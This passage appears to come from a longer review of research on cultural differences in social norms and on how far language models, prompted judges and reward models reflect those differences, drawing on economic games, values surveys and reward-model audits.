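The user's examples set the 30% threshold, so it would also be unfair to blame the method for it. A Machiguenga user could give the model examples of low offers to accept. Kwon and colleagues tested this kind of control with ten people in another bargaining task, in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each person chose a negotiating style, picked three sample negotiations, and explained whether each one showed that style. The styles included polite, considerate, stubborn and ambitious. The participants rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 on average for matching their chosen style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the reversed labels.

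A stated preference can therefore override the prior if the user states it well. For the stubborn style, replacing the word "stubborn" with a synonym reduced the accuracy of the model's judgements from 97% to 91%, but changing or removing the explanations reduced it to 79%. The greater risk is that users will leave part of their preference unstated. A user who asks only for "a fair deal" leaves the model to set the threshold. Even a user who gives a threshold may not think to add that very generous offers are unwelcome, because everyone they know takes that for granted.

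### The Moral Machine

The field experiments covered a few hundred pairs of players. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked far more people what they wanted a machine to do in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, killing different people or animals in each case, and visitors chose the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

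The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Varying these together let the researchers estimate how much each affected people's choices. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

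The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. The same clusters appeared among people who had looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation are unlikely to explain them. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries, the more its choices in the game tended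 to differ too (a correlation of 0.49).

Many of these differences are in the strength of a preference that most people share, but they can still change a decision when two preferences conflict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every life counts for 1 point and that youth adds 2.5 points on the world average but only 1.5 in a particular country. A car must hit either one teenager or three elderly people. On the average weights, the teenager counts for 3.5 points and the elderly people for 3, so the car should spare the teenager. On the local weights, the teenager counts for 2.5, so the car should spare the elderly people. A reward based on the world average would get this case wrong in that country.

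The main criticism of the study is that participants found the website and chose to play, so they do not necessarily represent their countries. A scholar quoted in George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy* (2018) raised this objection. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin opposed using the results for policy in a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking* (2019). Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably resembles the tech-savvy part of the population, and that governments should not treat the data as the final word. They answer that the clusters match cultural groupings known from other research, which would be surprising if the data were mostly noise.

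That is a reasonable defence of the broad pattern but not of any single country's figures. The sample could also understate the real differences between countries if internet users who enjoy the same online game are more alike across countries than their compatriots are. Or it could create differences that do not exist between the wider populations, if these users are a richer and more unusual group in some countries than in others.

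Visitors also had to pick one outcome and could not ask the car to ignore age or status, so choosing to spare the younger person does not prove that someone wants machines to take age into account. Preference pairs for reward models have the same weakness when labellers cannot mark two responses as equally good.

### From people's choices to a model's

These experiments measure differences that a reward may need to reflect, but they don't test whether a language model reflects them. The Ultimatum Game is difficult to use for that test because it is so well known. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, after researchers induced sadness or disgust in language models, most of the models refused unfair offers more often, as people do. The paper warns that the models may have learned this from published descriptions of the human results. Kwon and colleagues had a similar suspicion about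 other well-known games. When they rearranged the usual pay-offs, GPT-3 became worse at picking the outcomes that met most of the aims they tested.

The results from the 15 societies are also public, and *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) uses a language model to simulate players from several of them. But a model that can imitate a Machiguenga player on request may not use the same information when someone simply asks it whether an offer is fair.

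A model's choices also depend on how researchers prompt it, and can vary with the language. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models play several economic games, including the Ultimatum Game. Assigning a model a persona, such as an occupation, changed its preferences. Requiring it to pick from a list instead of answering freely changed the results in about half of the games. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that when models played one version of the Ultimatum Game with each other, the responder's earnings in Gujarati differed from those in English and Hindi, while the proposer's earnings did not differ significantly between any of the languages tested.

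Finally, people may not hold machines to the standards they apply to each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and US to rate how socially appropriate various choices were, and paid them extra for matching the most common rating. When the recipient could not refuse, participants rated offers from a language model acting for a person as less appropriate than the same offers from a human. They also considered it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a human's. But they did not object more to a machine refusing an offer than to a person refusing one. Human norms may therefore be a better guide for an agent that responds to offers than for one that makes them, at least in Britain and America.

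## Questionnaires given to language models and to people

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to check whether language models reflect the differences between societies. They give a model the questions from a survey that people in many countries have answered, and usually tell it to reply with just a number. Because a model's answers vary, they often ask each question several times and compare the model's average answer with each country's.

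Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's in two ways. For each country, they can check how closely the model's overall pattern of answers matches that of people there. For each question, they can check whether the model's answers vary between countries as people's do. If people everywhere find laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, a model that gives every country the same ratings will match each country's overall pattern fairly well but reproduce none of the differences between countries.

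The wording of the prompt determines what the researchers measure. If they specify no country or culture, the model's judgements form its default profile. They can also name a country or write the prompt in another language.

### Early results with values surveys

In 2023, Atari and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how closely the model's answers tracked people's average answers across the survey. A published index of cultural distance from the United States covered 49 of the nations. The more distant a nation was on this index, the less its people's answers tended to resemble the model's (correlation r = −0.70).

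Similarity correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income per head and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. The model's answers may therefore fit rich countries generally rather than the United States in particular. Its answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and among the least similar were those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

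The researchers also gave the model two psychological tasks. In one, the model picked the two most closely related items out of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the model listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". It mostly gave personal characteristics and few family or social roles, as WEIRD people do when describing themselves, although the average person is not WEIRD.

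Henrich's website lists the paper by Atari and colleagues only as a 2023 preprint, and the model it tested is long out of date. But Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found a similar tilt using a different method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They used ten survey questions to place five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on a map with 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. All five models leaned towards self-expression, and their default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

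Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between its answers and those of people in the real country from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But the distance shrank for only 71% of countries. GPT-4o's default answers happened to be close to those of Finns, and telling it to answer as a Finn increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Telling a model where a guest comes from can therefore make its judgement worse.

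### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Values surveys cover subjects like religion and respect for authority, which have little to do with a robot's choice of greeting. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) instead tested judgements of ordinary behaviour. It used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant.

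The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give, and repeated each question five times. After exploring GPT-5's answers, they registered two predictions before querying the other three models: that the models would understate the differences between societies, and that they would do better on behaviours people consider vulgar. Both held for all three models.

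| Model | Spread between societies (people = 1) | Match to differences between societies (mean r) | Spread within a society (people = 1) | Match within a society (mean r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 0.87 |

The first column of figures measures compression. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of people's average ratings. This ratio was below a half for every model. Small samples make societies look more different than they are, but correcting for this raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern for broad values: the models' answers for all countries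 were close to the middle of the scale.

Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. A reward built on these estimates would exaggerate the difference between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour and understate the differences between societies. In the formula for the trained policy, exaggerated gaps in reward have the same effect as stronger optimisation pressure.

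These models often ranked the societies incorrectly, an error that halving every difference between societies would not cause. The correlation between their estimates and people's ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 means that the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. Depending on the model, the correlation was below 0.3 in 49% to 66% of scenarios.

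The simple formula for compression, in which a model keeps a fraction k of each society's distance from the average, is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that the model gets the direction right. Eriksson and colleagues also measured how far a model's estimate moved, on average, for each point of a society's distance from the average of all societies. This is a better guide to k, and it ranged from 0.17 to 0.44 across models and world regions. Survey noise makes these figures somewhat too low, but they are still well below the 0.625 that the robot in the earlier example needed to avoid a positive reward for an unwelcome handshake.

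#### Why kissing is easier than talking

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other models.

The survey results suggest a possible reason. Participants chose what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem: that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The more often they chose "vulgar", the better the models identified which societies disapproved. This held after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how much societies differed over the behaviour, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.54. The other two complaints had much weaker or negative correlations with accuracy.

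One possible explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so more of this information reaches the training data. Few people write about where it is acceptable to talk. The explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. It did not include greetings, which are hard to classify because hardly anyone would call a bow vulgar, yet travel guides discuss bows and handshakes at length.

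#### Richer societies and better estimates

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. Across the 85 societies with a Human Development Index score, the correlation between development and error ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 after the researchers corrected for any tendency of the models to rate a society too high or too low overall. This looks like strong evidence that models have better information about rich countries.

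Most of the link with development disappeared when the researchers accounted for two features of the survey ratings. More developed societies tended to have less unusual norms, and their average ratings varied more from one scenario to the next. Both features make a society easier to estimate, even for a model with no specific information about it. For example, the models' ratings were spread too widely, so they fit societies whose own ratings are widely spread. After the adjustment, the link remained statistically significant for only two of the four models, and it was weak in both. The adjustment may also remove too much, because development and the spread of ratings are too closely related for the analysis to fully separate them.

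All four models captured more of a society's departures from the average in Asia than in the West, which also counts against the idea that models simply represent Western societies more accurately. Some of the differences between regions may instead result from compression, where models pull every society towards the average. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Compression would produce this error if Western concerns were weaker than average.

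#### Faults in the survey or in the models

The human ratings came from convenience samples, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. This could explain a poor match if the models were estimating the general population's norms. But students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about university students raised its average correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's results on belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality also agreed fairly well with those of nationally representative surveys.

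It is less clear whether the models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models gave more locally appropriate responses when the prompt supplied the cultural context, so they must have held some knowledge that they did not use by default. But Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every prompt and still found strong compression, so naming a society is evidently not enough to bring out whatever other knowledge of everyday norms a model has.

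### Whose norms a model uses by default

Most reward prompts do not name a society. Eriksson and colleagues tested this case by having the models rate the 150 scenarios with no society mentioned. They then compared each model's ratings with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. For three of the four models, the ratings were closest to the estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to the estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

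A model's default profile resembles its own portrayal of the United States, but that portrayal is inaccurate, so the resemblance doesn't mean that the model judges behaviour as Americans do. When the researchers compared the default profiles with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90. GPT-4o's answers about Finland in the study by Tao and colleagues were also inaccurate.

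The models did not treat the United States as a typical country, which could otherwise have explained the resemblance to their picture of it. Their estimates for the United States ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of their estimates for the other societies. A plausible explanation is that a model given no information about the setting assumes an American one. If so, a household robot in Nairobi would have a reward based on a rough idea of American manners, which might suit neither Kenyans nor Americans.

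The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points when the prompt named a society. If a robot gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, this strictness could make some welcome greetings earn less than that.

### The language of the prompt

A person who speaks to a language model in Chinese gives it a hint about their culture, and *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that models respond to such hints. The researchers gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, its answers put more weight on relationships with others and on context. In English, they put more weight on independence and on analysing things separately. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same shift.

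Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, could not reproduce the effect reliably. They tested eight newer models, including versions of GPT and ERNIE, with 30 to 60 items in each of four experiments. Language made a difference only for a few models on particular tasks. The original items were not public, so Sun and Wang had to write their own, and the test was not an exact repeat. They also required the models to justify their answers. In one experiment they told the models, in both languages, to respond as an average Chinese person, which could have removed a difference between the languages.

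In a larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) explain how language can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. They put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. Some questions came from the World Values Survey and the rest from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The table shows the average correlation between models' and people's answers across countries.

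| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "reply as a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality in English, but the changes matched real differences between countries less well. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' answers with the overall pattern of answers in each country. When the models answered in Hindi as "a human", their answers had a correlation of 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.70 with Americans'. Asking them in English to answer as an Indian person did not help, as the correlations were 0.20 and 0.72. All the models, whether from American, European or Chinese companies, matched Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States best.

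Buying a model from a local company does not guarantee local values. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek closely matched Americans' survey answers, but did not match Chinese answers even when the researchers wrote in Chinese or named China. GPT-5 behaved the same way, but the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could come acceptably close to the answers from either country.

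Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found less compression than Eriksson and colleagues did. On average, their models' answers varied between countries almost as much as people's, but there were large differences between topics. The models' answers varied less than half as much as people's on whether homosexuality is justifiable, the question that people in different countries disagreed about most. They varied about twice as much as people's on the importance of science in daily life when the prompts were in local languages.

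Eriksson and colleagues found something similar when they repeated part of their study in local languages, using 30 scenarios and 16 societies. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the spread of the models' estimates moved 22% to 69% of the way towards people's. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, however, using each country's own language nearly doubled the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates without bringing them any closer to the real differences. No model, prompted in either English or Arabic, reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

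### How far the measurements can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question in *Randomness, Not Representation* whether questionnaires measure anything stable in a model. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes do not affect the meaning of a question, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

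Their study also found that a model's similarity to a culture on one or two dimensions was almost no help in predicting its similarity on the rest. Prompting a model to imitate a named country also worked badly. Even with prompts that software had optimised for the purpose, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other, so by this measure a randomly chosen foreign country is a better guide to a society's opinions than a model prompted to imitate it.

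The answer options can even create a bias. Earlier researchers had asked GPT-4o questions that forced it to choose, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A model can also be inconsistent about whether it answers as a human or as an AI. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that GPT-4, when not told to answer as a human, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any, so the average of its ratings represents neither answer.

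Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such surveys are worthless, and their criticism affects some of the findings described here more than others. It affects compression least. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100, and the spread of the estimates stayed between 39% and 55% of people's for every model and wording. The weak match to the pattern of differences also persisted. If a change of format moves the ratings for all societies up or down by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. These models also had to estimate other people's ratings, which has a right answer, rather than report their own preferences.

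The link with vulgarity is less certain. It was positive under every wording, but these checks covered only 30 scenarios, and the margin of error included zero in nine of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

The tilt towards rich, mostly Western countries is credible as a general direction because it appeared with different questionnaires, models and wordings. The studies don't reliably identify the closest country, which was the United States, Finland or the Netherlands, depending on the study and the model. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, but these only replaced "average human being" with similar phrases, and their ten questions are a narrow basis for judging a whole culture. Atari and colleagues asked many more questions. Their 1,000 repetitions measure how much the answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording. Claims that a prompt's language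 alone gives a model a different cultural outlook have the weakest support, given the results of Sun and Wang.

### Answering a survey and scoring behaviour

Even a reliable survey result would not show how a model gives rewards. Tao and colleagues caution that although people's answers to values surveys are known to correlate with their behavior, a language model's answers may not.

Khan and colleagues came closer to testing a prompted judge. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models which letters they preferred. The models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions differed significantly when they compared two letters side by side instead of rating each one separately. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the preferences on three dimensions, as did telling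 the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

Anyone who builds a prompted judge has to make the same choices. Kwon and colleagues asked for a verdict on one outcome at a time, while Klissarov and colleagues asked for comparisons, so the same model could produce rewards with different cultural leanings in the two set-ups. The letters are an imperfect test, though, because changing a letter's tone can also affect its quality. A letter that stresses short-term goals may be a worse application, so a lower mark does not necessarily reflect a cultural value.

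Auditing a reward model resembles a survey even less, because the model outputs only scores and researchers have to infer its values from them.

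## Audits of reward models: values and their origin

Researchers find out what a reward model values by writing several responses to the same prompt and checking which scores highest. This avoids some problems with questionnaires, since a reward model cannot refuse to answer or reply that an AI has no opinions. It also directly measures the differences in reward that shape a trained policy.

### Secular and self-expression values

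Ordinary preference pairs are poorly suited to such an audit. Someone might prefer one chatbot's reply about religion to another's because of its view of religion, its length or its tone. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore built artificial pairs for *EVALUESTEER*, controlling both the values and the style.

The researchers started with 24 questions from the World Values Survey, including the ten that place countries on its map of values. They matched each one with a question a real user had asked a chatbot, such as whether it considered family important. GPT-4o then wrote two replies, one leaning towards each end of the survey question, without mentioning the survey. The researchers also produced contrasting versions in four families of style: long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

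Finally, they created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, each from a real survey respondent, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each combination of user, question and style family gave six pairs of replies, for a total of 165,888 pairs (288 users × 24 questions × 4 style families × 6 pairs). In four of the six pairs, the replies differed in values, and in the other two they differed only in style.

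Ghate and colleagues tested six models. Four were prompted judges: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small versions of Llama and Qwen. The other two were reward models from the developer Skywork, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. Without information about the user, the models largely agreed in favouring replies that treated God as unimportant, expressed little national pride and did not call for more respect for authority. They also favoured replies that put quality of life and self-expression above economic and physical security. They differed most on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

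The models leaned strongly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression. They also tended to prefer replies that expressed low satisfaction with life and little interest in political participation, which are signs of survival values on the survey's map.

To see how common each combination of values is among people, the researchers divided about 94,000 survey respondents into four groups.

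| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular | 17.2% | 29.0% |

The models' preferences place them among the 29% of survey respondents who were secular and favoured self-expression. The largest group held the opposite values on both axes. The survey's percentages do not represent humanity as a whole, because it does not sample countries in proportion to their populations.

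*GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' values in English and Russian, gives reasons to interpret a model's position on this map cautiously. The index behind the map does not measure the same thing in every cultural region, and its axes rank societies in an order that many people would dispute. The units also differ, because a country's position comes from standardised survey answers, while a model's comes from how often it picks one kind of reply. The results of Ghate and colleagues are therefore good evidence of a direction on the map, but they do not identify a country whose values the models share. A secular position is also not necessarily a Western one, since Japan and China are more secular than the United States on the survey's own map.

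### Style and user profiles

Style influenced the models' choices more than values did. Most of the models preferred longer, colder and more difficult replies, although Gemini preferred short ones. The researchers then gave the models a user's profile and asked them to choose between a reply that matched the user's values and one that matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt did not say which mattered more, the models chose the reply that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The profiles contained many more statements about values than about style, but the preference for style remained when the researchers used four statements of each kind. A reward with this weakness could score a well-phrased but unwelcome greeting above a welcome one in plainer words.

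A profile helped the models choose correctly. Accuracy rose from 42%, which is worse than guessing, to about 75% for the best model when it had the user's full profile of roughly 200 statements on values and four on style. When the prompt contained only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%.

That last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given the relevant facts. It shows that the pairs have a recognisable right answer, not that models would do this well with real users. The drop to 75% is more informative because the pairs were the same and the only added difficulty was finding the relevant statements among many others. A designer who wants a robot to respect a guest's customs should therefore state the relevant custom instead of supplying a long biography, but this requires knowing which custom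 is relevant.

Asking the judge to reason before choosing improved accuracy on values by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 to 4 points for Qwen, but did not help Gemini or Llama. Even with a profile, the models were usually 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

All the replies were in English and came from one model, GPT-4o, so the test may miss values that this model expresses badly. Some replies meant to oppose a user's values were only neutral, which is a particular problem for topics such as abortion.

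### Whose opinions the scores match

Ghate and colleagues compared models with types of values. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared them with groups of people. Elle gave a reward model a survey question q together with each possible answer c, and converted the scores into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{\exp\big(r(q,c)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(r(q,c')\big)}$$

These are the shares that a trained policy would give the answers at β = 1 if its base model used them all equally often. Elle then measured the distance D between the model's shares and those of a group of people, and averaged over all the questions:

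$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \left(1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the shares are identical. For answers with a natural order, D is the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are, so confusing "very good" with "somewhat good" counts for less than confusing it with "very bad". For example, if a model gives two possible answers scores of 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. If 60% of a group chose the first answer, the distance is 0.13 and the alignment is 0.87.

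Elle ran this test in 2024 on seven open reward models, all of them now old. The main comparison used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 groups of people in the United States. Another used chatbot ratings from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

How well a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. For all PRISM participants together, alignment ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But when American groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the rankings were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and supporters of different parties (0.83), much lower for ethnic groups (0.30), and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

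The models best matched people from the American South and people with less schooling. They also did relatively well for people with incomes below $30,000. They did worst for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. This differs from a WEIRD bias, which would favor educated and rich people.

The way Elle measured alignment may explain part of this pattern. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score will appear to share the opinions of a group whose members disagree a lot, because their answers are also spread fairly evenly. The same model will appear to serve a group badly if most members give the same answer, as people with strong religious or political views often do. Comparisons with groups within the United States also can't show how well a model fits people in other societies.

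#### Stereotypes

Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model scores three answers to the question of who planted the bomb: the Muslim did, the Christian did, or nobody can tell. Some versions add that the Christian confessed.

The seven models did not share a pattern. One never gave its highest score to "unknown", while another strongly favoured it. UltraRM was among the most accurate on these questions, but when a different test had models score possible continuations of a description of someone, it consistently preferred the stereotyped ones. A good result on one stereotype test is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is free of stereotypes.

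#### Prompts that name a group

Telling the models which group to represent had little effect. Elle tried a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question and answer about the person's background. The effect sizes ranged from 0.06 to 0.15 out of a maximum of 1, and most models matched the groups better without any of these prompts.

Ghate and colleagues got much larger improvements from their profiles. They tested newer models, but their profiles also stated people's opinions directly, and opinions are hard to predict from sex or income. For the greeting robot, Elle's prompts are like "the guest is Japanese", while the relevant statements in Ghate's profiles are closer to "the guest prefers to bow".

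### An early audit of opinions about countries

Before these studies, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined how the reward model Starling scored different countries. When the prompt asked the chatbot where it was from, Starling scored replies that named English-speaking Western countries higher than replies that named countries in the Middle East or Africa.

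For a broader test, the researchers collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They had Starling score the names of 181 countries as answers to each question, and reversed the ranking for questions about something bad. On average, Starling rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States.

The researchers then compared Starling's ranking with polls in which Americans said how favourably they saw other countries. Across 21 countries, the correlation was 0.93 with a 2017 poll and 0.85 with a 2023 poll. This fits the idea that Starling had absorbed American opinions but does not prove it. Canada and Japan were near the top of the list and North Korea was at the bottom, and people in many other countries might have ranked them similarly.

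The bias also did not carry over to the chatbot that Starling's developers trained with the reward model. The chatbot's ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other chatbots with the same base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries seldom came up in training, so the rewards for answering them had no effect. A skewed reward therefore does not necessarily produce an agent that acts on it. A robot that greets guests throughout its training might still learn the bias, because it would receive the skewed rewards constantly.

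The researchers did find a shift towards American opinions when they compared chatbots with their base models on 245 questions from international surveys. The Llama 2 base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but the finished chatbot agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in agreement between Americans and Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in the Americans' favour, while the gaps between Americans and both Germans and Australians did not change significantly. Other chatbots showed similar trends. The reward may not have caused the shift, because the chatbots were also trained to imitate example answers.

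### Scoring every possible word

In all these audits, the researchers chose which responses to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every response of a given length. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Tokens are the words and parts of words from which a language model builds text. Models based on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 of them, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 had 256,000.

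This method produced the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" in two reward models from the same developer. It also found answers that researchers might not have thought to test. One model gave "blacks" a score of −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The paper suggests training against harmful text may have caused this. If labellers often reject offensive remarks about a group, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's name.

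A year later, Christian and colleagues used dictionaries from psychology to measure the difference between Llama and Gemma. The dictionaries cover agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which relate to a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which relate to bonds with other people. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and tested six reward models based on Llama and four based on Gemma.

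On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect approval. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which the researchers describe as a medium-sized effect.

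The difference is relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 and none.

A second dictionary covered moral concerns. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher as both the best and the worst thing, so these differences do not simply reflect approval.

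#### The same split in the base models

To find out where the split came from, the researchers looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves give to the same words. They found the same split in both the versions that follow instructions and the original versions trained only to predict text.

They also rearranged the formula for the trained policy to give the reward that would turn one model into another:

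$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\text{base}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

With Gemma as the base and Llama as π, a high score means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to use a word. The logarithm can be very large for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" then ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size.

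### Training on identical data

The reward models in these tests came from several developers, who may have used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for every model.

With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers also varied the size of a second collection from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More pairs reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to narrow it substantially. The choice of collection made little difference.

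Even that many pairs did not always close the gap. In a further experiment, a reward model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the one based on Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after about 100,000 pairs. The researchers also examined two reward models from another team, which still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

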